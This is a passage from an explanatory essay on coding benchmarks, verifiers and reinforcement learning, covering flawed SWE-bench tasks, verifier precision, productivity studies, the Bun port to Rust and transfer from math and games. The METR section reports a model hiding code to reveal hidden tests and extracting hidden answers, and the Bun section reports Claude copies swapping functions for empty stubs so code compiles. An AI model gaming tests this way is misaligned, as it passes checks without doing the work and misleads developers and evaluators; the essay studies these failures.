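Some models could also get past the flawed tests by remembering details that the issues left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the web framework Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. Like a port number, the name could have been different, and the model knew it from human records. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce some original fixes or problem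 descriptions nearly word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the collection and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on the collection, now labels it "Flawed".

The recommendation lasted until July, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers, five to a task, counted 249. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

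This time the reviewers also found many tests that accepted incomplete fixes. This was the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the agent review. Leading models had gone from passing 23.3 percent of SWE-bench Pro to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points came from them. Those passes could be incomplete fixes, good guesses at unstated requirements or remembered solutions, and the score doesn't distinguish them from sound work.

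OpenAI attributes the problem to the source of the tasks. Maintainers and contributors often discuss a change at length before they accept it, and the tests they write check that particular change. They did not design the issue and the tests as a self-contained exam.

### The cost of wrong verdicts in training

Bad tests in a benchmark mislead people who read the scores, and in a training loop they also change what the model learns. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of this effect in a simple form of training, in which a model writes many programs, a verifier picks some, and the model learns to imitate those.

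In one experiment, a model with 14 billion parameters wrote small video games. A weak verifier only opened each project in the game engine, and accepted 887 of 888. A strict one required the game to launch without errors, and only 73 of the 887 did. One round of training on games that the weak verifier had accepted left the model where it started, with about 9 percent of its games on new themes launching cleanly. One round with the strict verifier raised this to 13.6 percent, and three rounds to 42.2 percent. (Launching cleanly doesn't make a game good, though a separate check found that more of the later games also matched their descriptions.)

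In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues controlled the verifier's precision, the share of accepted programs that are really correct. They always trained on 1,300 solutions to introductory programming problems, but replaced some of the correct ones with wrong ones. Here "correct" means that a program passes every test:

| Precision | Gain on new problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
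| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the verifier's precision, while rejecting correct programs did no measurable harm. When the verifier rejected three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem and the researchers replaced them with other correct ones, the result changed by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the solutions with wrong ones lowered the result by 1.6 points. A developer who trains this way can use a very strict verifier, provided that enough correct programs still pass.

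That advice doesn't apply to GRPO, which penalizes rejected programs. Suppose all eight attempts at the pylint task fix the problem, but only one names its function `get_annotation`. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training pushes the model away from seven good solutions and toward guessing names. When Zhou and colleagues made a verifier reject a quarter of the correct programs under GRPO, 60.8 percent of the model's attempts were correct at the end of training, compared with 69.6 percent under an accurate verifier. They couldn't establish whether wrong rejections harm performance on new problems more than wrong acceptances do, because the difference was within the noise.

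These experiments used small models and short tasks, and the exact proportions may not hold for agents that work on whole projects. If they roughly hold, the lenient tests in SWE-bench Pro point to a problem for anyone who trains on similar tasks, and the strict tests are a problem mainly for those who use GRPO or a similar method.

### Passing without solving the task

An agent that can run commands can also look for the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source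 code that contained the expected answer.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so a handful of disputed passes can move the estimate by weeks. Based on other evidence, METR thinks Sol isn't far ahead of competing models.

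METR didn't identify what caused the cheating, and says the wording of the instructions can also affect how often it happens. But a reward for passing tests is the same whether an agent repairs the program or finds an existing solution, so training can strengthen either habit. Developers can block the ways of cheating they know about. For example, Wei and colleagues restored the original test files and deleted the version history, where other researchers had noticed that agents could find the fixes.

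## What tests do not measure in software engineering

Suppose an agent repairs the billing system's leap-year bug without cheating, and every test passes. The tests don't measure whether the customer's accountant will accept the new totals, whether the next programmer can follow the date code, or whether the monthly invoice run now takes nine hours instead of one. If the agent also added a page that compares one month's bill with another's, the tests don't measure whether anybody will open it.

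People could write down some of the missing information before the work starts, and an agent could then learn it from human records. The rest appears only when the program is in use, so somebody has to get it from live experience:

| What makes the change good | What people can write down in advance | What appears only in use |
|---|---|---|
| It does what users meant | The request, sample invoices, tax rules | Expectations that users notice only when a change breaks them |
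| Others can maintain it | Style rules and the maintainers' standards | Whether the design suits the changes people want two years later |
| It copes with real load | Limits on time and memory, recordings of past traffic | Mixtures of traffic and outside faults that nobody thought to record |
| Somebody wanted it | Requests, interviews, experience with similar features | Whether people use it |

Some expectations are common to many users, just as some conventions are common among Diplomacy players, and a model can learn those from text. The accountant could also have explained her rounding in one sentence, but nobody knew to ask her about it.

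Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, can write down much of what makes code maintainable. AI Beat (2026) reports that the company Cognition had more than 20 of them do this for a benchmark called FrontierCode. Each spent over 40 hours building tasks, at least 800 hours in total, and every task comes with a list of criteria written by the project's own maintainer.

A computer can already check some of these standards. Many projects have a continuous integration pipeline, which builds each proposed change, runs the tests and applies rules about style and security. *SwingArena* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against the pipelines of real projects. One model writes a patch, and another writes a new test meant to expose a fault in it. The second model loses a point if its test rejects the original human patch. This discourages unreasonable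 tests, but it also means that no test can count against a fault that both patches share.

Design decisions take longer to judge. Harvard Edge's *Week 3* (2025), from a Harvard course, points out that no simple test shows whether an architectural decision was right. Storing one plan per customer in a billing system looks sensible until the company starts selling two plans to the same customer.

Under load, a service's behavior also depends on conditions outside its code. Migdał, in *AI for coding is still playing Go, not StarCraft*, gives the example of a long series of errors from a service, which might be caused by an overloaded server, a fault at the cloud provider, or something else entirely. Engineers have to infer the cause from logs and measurements, and they often can't reproduce the problem from the code alone. They can record a day's traffic and replay it on a test copy, which lets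 them reuse some live experience in tests, but the recording won't include faults that first occur later.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with maintainers' judgements. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it makes it part of the project.) Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who or what had written them. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

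The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68 percent. METR divides each model's approval rate by this figure to adjust its score. If the maintainers approve a model's patches for 34 percent of the issues, its adjusted score is 50.

After this adjustment, approval scores were still 24 points below test scores on average (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without it. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

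Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor. The Decoder stresses that many of the rejected patches didn't work. Better tests could have caught some of these, and written standards could cover some of the complaints about style. The maintainers judged the patches by reading the code, without watching anyone use it. The gap therefore shows how much the tests left out, but very little of it is evidence that live experience is needed.

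METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The models are now old. It also isn't clear whether the gap is growing. METR found that approval scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when it includes only models that led the field at their release.

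### One company's attempt to double its output

Maintainers in an experiment have time to read each patch. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens at a company when the number of patches rises quickly. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

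The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests per month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of that increase came from AI. To estimate AI's share, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after she started using the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use.

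The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the smaller figure isn't statistically significant. The gains may be smaller in old code because it contains more assumptions that nobody wrote down, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

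The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, didn't become a larger share of all changes. Developers also didn't follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on outages or on how hard the code was to maintain. The study ended ten months after the announcement, too early to detect a design that causes trouble after two years.

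The size of AI's effect is uncertain too. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the most eager may have changed their habits at the same time. The average increase after adoption was 42 percent under one statistical method, but 14 and 18 percent under two others that compared adopters only with people who hadn't started yet. Neither of these lower figures was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, so its gains are probably larger than most companies could expect.

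### More code, few more users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, from lines of code to the people who might use the finished product. The study combined public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub with Microsoft's records of AI tool use for more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with current developers who had no recorded AI use would be misleading, because many of those developers use AI privately.

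They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish.

| Measure | After adopting all three, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
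| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage of production combines what arrives from the previous stage with human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, a low value. With that elasticity, and with made-up equal weights for the two inputs, the output of one stage is

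$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here *X* is the incoming code and *H* is the human effort, and both start at 1. If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by just 26 percent, because people still have to review the code and prepare the release.

The researchers also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 in most of them, and sharply in two. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps didn't get even a modest audience.

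This could mean that the additional apps are poor, or that people take a long time to discover and adopt new software. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The release figures are also ambiguous, because a project that publishes a new version on the first of every month shows no increase in releases, even if each version is much better than the last. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, such as billing systems.

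Neither productivity study compares models that learned from users with models that didn't. AI tools' lack of information about what people want could explain the results, but a shortage of reviewers or low demand for new apps could explain them equally well. The studies show that an increase in code leads to a much smaller increase in useful software, but they don't show that live experience in training would close the gap.

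### Porting Bun with the old program as the specification

In some large projects, people have already decided nearly everything that tests usually leave open. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote most of it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Memory management mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program can run.

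In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate all 535,496 lines. The work took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May, with about 64 copies running at peak. It would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

He first spent three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and tried the method on three files. The main work then ran in loops:

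1. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others looked for differences from the original, and a fourth made corrections. This continued through all 1,448 files.
2. The Rust compiler listed everything it couldn't accept, including about 16,000 errors after one reorganisation. More copies worked through the list.
3. Bun's own tests ran on the result, and each failure went to another group of copies. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

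The tests worked for both versions because Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, not Zig. On one system, the suite has about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Every test passed before Sumner merged the new code, and he confirmed that none had been skipped.

Sumner used these loops to finish a job, not to train a model, but developers could train one in the same closed loop, with the compiler and the tests as judges. For an input that no test covers, a computer can also run both versions and compare them:

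$$\text{new}(x)=\text{old}(x)$$

The slow pair-counting program could check the fast one in the same way. A developer who doesn't know how Bun should treat a strange file name can run the old program and see what it does in a fraction of a second, without asking a user. Translating Bun is close to an S-type task in Lehman's terms, although Bun itself is an E-type program.

That specification came from real-world use. Sumner had started Bun in 2021, and by 2026 its code and tests included years of responses to users' problems. An agent could rely on this work without meeting any users, but it couldn't have learned from the old program which feature to build next.

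When Sumner asked for code that compiles, some copies of Claude replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepts. He noticed and told the reviewing copies to reject these workarounds.

All the tests passed, but 19 known regressions still got through, which the team has since fixed. In one case, the translation left a temporary value of 64 where the original had used up to 2,048. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A computer could have found this by running both versions on a big enough project, but somebody would have had to think of including such a project.

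The Rust version of Bun has worked well in practice. Version 1.4 fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. In one test that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed, apart from a slightly faster start. Willison found the new version number in his copy of Claude Code before Bun's developers had officially released that version.

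Maintainability is harder to judge so soon. Sumner kept the new code close to the old in structure, and says that anyone who understands one understands the other. He plans to make it more like ordinary Rust over time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an Anthropic model that wasn't yet public. The 11 days don't include the later security reviews or fixes for problems that users found. Still, the port is strong evidence that closed loops can produce software of this size, at least when a working version already exists.

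### Training on users' reactions

When no old version exists, developers can try to learn from their tools' users. In a code editor with AI suggestions, the programmer accepts or rejects each one, which provides a simple signal. A study by He and colleagues took acceptance rates from the logs of Cursor, an AI code editor, and of Claude Code. This is live experience in the narrow sense, since programmers judge the suggestions while they work.

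A developer could turn this signal into a reward by paying *a* points for an accepted suggestion, subtracting *b* for a rejected one and giving nothing when the editor makes no suggestion. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the average reward for suggesting something is

$$pa-(1-p)b$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the editor should make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Training therefore teaches the model when to stay silent as well as what to suggest.

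Training on programmers' reactions to code can teach a model preferences that nobody has written down. If a company's programmers keep rejecting code that rounds invoices upward, a model trained on their reactions will learn to avoid it. If their reactions are pooled with everyone else's, the model will mostly learn habits that many programmers share and will miss that company's rounding preference.

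The reward can also be higher for trivial help than for substantial help. The model might finish the current word, which the programmer accepts 99 percent of the time, or write a whole function, which she accepts 40 percent of the time. With the same values of *a* and *b*, the word earns 2.96 points on average and the function 0.6, even though the function would save her far more work. The acceptance rate may therefore rise only because the model has become more cautious.

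Live reactions are also hard to use with the training methods that work well on contest problems. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a programmer won't judge eight versions of the same line. She sees one suggestion and moves on, so there is no way to learn how she would have reacted to a different one. The model also gets no feedback on suggestions it never makes.

An accepted suggestion may still be wrong, and reactions that say more about quality take longer to arrive:

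| Reaction | Typical delay | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer accepts a suggestion | Seconds | She may not have read it carefully |
| A project merges a change | Hours to weeks | Some reviewers hardly look |
| Somebody reverts or repairs it | Days to months | Many faults stay hidden, and later changes can cause new ones |
| People use the product | Months | Price, publicity and rival products matter too |

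Merges are a noisy signal of code quality. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had previously accepted. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. It also found that contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

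Merges can also become weaker evidence of good code while a model trains on them. At the company that tried to double its output, the number of changes grew faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. A model rewarded for merges there could have received more reward each month without writing better code.

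## Whether skills from closed loops carry over to other work

Users' reactions arrive slowly and can mislead, so developers would like to rely on them less. One hope is that practice on games, contests and proofs builds general reasoning, and that a model that reasons well enough needs little live experience to work on something like a billing system. For this to be true, practice on one kind of task has to improve the model at quite different tasks, and better reasoning has to make up for facts the model has never come across, such as the accountant's rounding.

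### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI system could quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson put more weight on the knowledge that people build up in each field, and on specialised components from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because it played better than earlier versions with a simpler design and without centuries of human Go knowledge.

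He granted that Go "is a closed system allowing for self-play", and he anticipated the objection that the wider world might contain "lots of empirical bits", facts that people have gathered over centuries and that a program can't work out for itself. He doubted that this would slow an AI down for long, since people learn such facts from each other.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data. He argued that many such tools beat people at particular tasks, but most real problems require complicated combinations of them. He therefore saw little evidence about systems as broad as the economy in one strong program that relies mainly on one simple tool.

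Neither of them could point to any transfer from AlphaGo Zero, because its network takes in only a Go board and can only play Go. Transfer can be tested in language models, which can practise poker and then take a mathematics exam. Language models also partly match what each man expected. Their design is simple and general, but they got most of their knowledge from human text, which contains a great many of Yudkowsky's empirical bits.

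### Mathematics practice and other tests

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 published models that had received extra training in reasoning. They measured transfer by dividing a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}}=\frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}\times 100$$

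If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50 percent and its other scores by 10 percent, the index is 20. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored higher on this index than models trained by imitation, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. But the models also differed in size, training data and starting point, any of which could have caused the difference.

The researchers therefore trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same 47,000 or so mathematics problems. One copy imitated solutions by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions, and GRPO rewarded correct final answers. These are the scores in percent:

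| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

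With reinforcement learning, the model improved at programming without practising it. With imitation, it got worse at programming and much worse at following instructions.

This may be because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, and so changes it less than imitation does. In one test, the models had to write an email to a boss announcing a resignation. Huan and colleagues counted the tokens in each answer that the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the answer from the reinforcement learning copy and 158 in the answer from the imitation copy, including many cases of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The imitation copy had picked up these habits from long mathematical solutions and used them outside mathematics too.

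Some of the gains are probably less impressive than they look, because a model fresh from pretraining often rambles or puts its answer where the marking program can't find it. A score of 10 percent on simple questions about a conversation suggests this problem, as does a planning score that jumps by more than 50 points under either method. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training runs mostly improved formatting.

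### Practice without an answer key

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison with a four-billion-parameter model. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts with the same algorithm, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Rewards came from either a check of the final answer or a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences and given no answer key.

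| Prompts | Source of reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Check of the answer | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Everyday requests | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

After the model practised mathematics with answer checks, the share of MATH500 problems on which it reasoned wrongly fell from 26.6 to 19.6 percent. Formatting errors were rare from the start, so better formatting doesn't explain this gain.

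Mathematics practice also added 24 points in code, though the problems included almost no programming. Practice on everyday requests added just as much in code and nearly as much in mathematics, so the improvement can't depend on anything special about mathematics or on having an exact verifier. My best guess is that almost any sensible practice gets a small model to make better use of what it learned in pretraining, and Yin and colleagues' data fit this explanation. About 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain.

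Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. On open-ended requests, models trained with answer checks scored at most 35.1 percent when another language model compared their answers with a reference model's. A published model that had practised on 46 times as many checkable questions scored 30.3 percent. Closed-loop practice taught these models little about what people like in an answer. They learned that mainly from the reward model, which was trained on records of people's choices, without any live contact during training.

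### Practising on games and puzzles

Games are further from the subjects of these tests. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model plays both sides, writes out its reasoning before every move and gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. The reward is then adjusted for the average result in that game and seat:

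$$A_{G,p}=R_p-b_{G,p}$$

*R* is the result for player *p*, and *b* is a running average of that player's results in game *G*. The correction keeps the model from getting credit for moving first in tic-tac-toe. Without it, the model gradually stopped writing down any reasoning.

They then tested the models on eight collections of questions, mostly in mathematics and science:

| Starting model | Before | After imitating 25,000 expert games | After self-play |
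|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Liu and colleagues think the models carried ways of reasoning over from games to mathematics. A poker player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet can fold and lose one chip, or call and lose two. The model learned to write out both cases and compare them. Another language model found this case-by-case style in 72 percent of the games and 71 percent of the mathematics solutions from late in training. Expected-value calculations carried over less well, appearing in 78 percent of games and 28 percent of solutions.

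The table also supports a more modest explanation, that training on games mainly helped the models use skills they already had. The first three models had little or no training after pretraining, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4 percent, nearly as high as training on all three games. A game with three cards can't teach algebra, so the model must already have learned algebra from human text. Poker may mainly have trained it to reason before answering.

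Training against an opponent that moved at random, however, made the model worse. Training against a fixed opponent, another company's language model, helped at first, but the gains levelled off as the model learned to exploit it.

Games can also teach tricks that are useless elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of "King beats Queen", a rule that helps in poker but not in solving equations. Its own version of game training, designed to favour reasoning that transfers, improved the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model at mathematics, general reasoning and code.

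Transfer between code and mathematics can also be stronger in one direction. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), small models learned to pick the best of several answers. Practice on mathematics improved their choices in code, but practice on code did little to improve their choices in mathematics. According to the paper, this is partly because of unreliable tests. In *GlyphBench* (2026), which compares training on games with training on mathematics and code, rewards rose quickly in mathematics but more slowly and erratically in code. If the explanation about tests is right, a poor verifier limits both what a model learns about the task it practises and what it can use elsewhere.

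### Counting success in many attempts

All these gains could mean that practice gives a model new abilities, or that it makes the model use its existing abilities more often. Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. To estimate it for one problem, they draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

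$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

A model can get better by one value of *k* and worse by another. Take a made-up test with two problems:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
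| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 97% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more useful to anyone who wants one answer, but the model can no longer solve a problem that it used to solve if given several attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, code and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on olympiad-style mathematics and tested it on new problems of the same kind:

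| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school contest, the untrained version of a similar model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that current training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning, and that the original model limits what the trained one can do. Imitating a stronger model, however, raised pass@k at every value of *k* they tested. So imitation can teach a model methods it lacks, though in Huan and colleagues' experiment it also did more damage to other skills.

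Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful answers to the hardest problems. After they removed problems that were easy to guess, the untrained model had at least one sound argument for five of the six hard problems they could judge. Lucky guesses are much less likely in code, and the pattern there was similar, although in one sample of contest problems the trained model solved one that the untrained model never did.

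A high pass@256 is also less useful in practice than it sounds. In a programming contest, a system can run its 256 programs and throw out most of the bad ones. A company with 256 versions of a billing change, all of which pass its tests, has no easy way to find the one its customers will accept. A model that is usually right is much more useful to that company than one that is occasionally right.

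### Replies from longer and different training

The experiment in the table stopped after 450 steps, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change the result. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, researchers restarted training where progress seemed to have stopped and continued for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent even when they ignored formatting mistakes. They consider this increase a modest but real gain in reasoning.

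The same paper also supports the sceptics. It identifies 29 school mathematics problems for which a small model's most likely answer was wrong before reinforcement learning and correct after it. Given repeated attempts at each problem, the original model solved 23.5 percent of them on average in one attempt, 78 percent within eight and all 29 within 64.

Yin and colleagues found that training on mathematics or everyday requests raised pass@k on AIME problems for every *k* up to 32. This only partly conflicts with Yue and colleagues, whose untrained models often caught up with the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a larger gain in a seven-billion-parameter model trained only on logic puzzles, which went from 16.0 to 36.0 percent on very hard mathematics, measured by pass@32. But the training combined imitation with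 reinforcement learning, so some of the gain may have come from copying puzzle solutions.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling the order of practice problems with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original limits. Suppose, for example, that a problem needs two unusual steps, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking each. It would solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so it would almost certainly fail all of 256 attempts, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. If practising on easier problems that need only one of the steps raised both chances to one half, the model would solve the original problem in one attempt out of four.

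There is no clean line between learning something new and becoming more reliable, because the answer depends on how many attempts are realistic. The model could already do each step before training, but anyone testing it would say that it can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually give a correct answer. Two random players would also eventually produce a perfect game of Go, but that doesn't mean AlphaGo Zero learned nothing.

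*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), which reports on Qwen and Gemma models trained on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems, also argues that the conflicting findings about transfer and new abilities can be reconciled.

### From general training to contests and software

Skills can also carry over into closed-loop tasks from elsewhere. OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC finals, reportedly without training specifically for that contest. This is limited evidence of carry-over, because the models could still have practised on thousands of other programming problems, and OpenAI hasn't published a list of what they practised on.

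Experiments with known training data are more informative. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work by the same group, in which a model practised long office tasks that required several tools but no software engineering. Its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 20.5 to 26.3 percent. Office work and software repair both require an agent to keep track of a long job, use tools and notice when something has failed, and these skills may be what carried over.

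The group's newer experiment trained a model on 1,700 programming tasks built by experts. After one pass through the tasks, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks, so the tasks couldn't have been copied from them. A fifth benchmark had jobs lasting several hours, far longer than anything in training. Self-play on planted bugs had similarly made a model better at repairing bugs described in English.

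These results are useful to people who build software agents. But the outside benchmarks still have prepared tasks and a scoring procedure, so moving from one benchmark to another is a smaller change than moving from benchmarks to the accountant's invoices.

### An experiment on practical work

If models with higher contest scores also fixed more bugs for paying customers, that would not show that contest practice caused the improvement. A developer with more computing power can train a larger model on more text, more contest problems and more repositories, which would improve both results even if contest practice did nothing for customers. Huan and colleagues had the same problem with their 20 models and solved it by training copies of a single model.

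An experiment on practical work could train copies of one model on contest problems, real repositories or everyday requests, using the same amount of extra computing power for each, and leave some copies without extra training. The everyday requests are needed because, as Yin and colleagues' results show, a general benefit of extra training could otherwise be mistaken for a benefit of contests. Maintainers would review the patches without knowing which copy wrote them, and customers would use the accepted changes for a few months. The researchers would have to repeat the training several times, because differences between runs can be as large as the effect.

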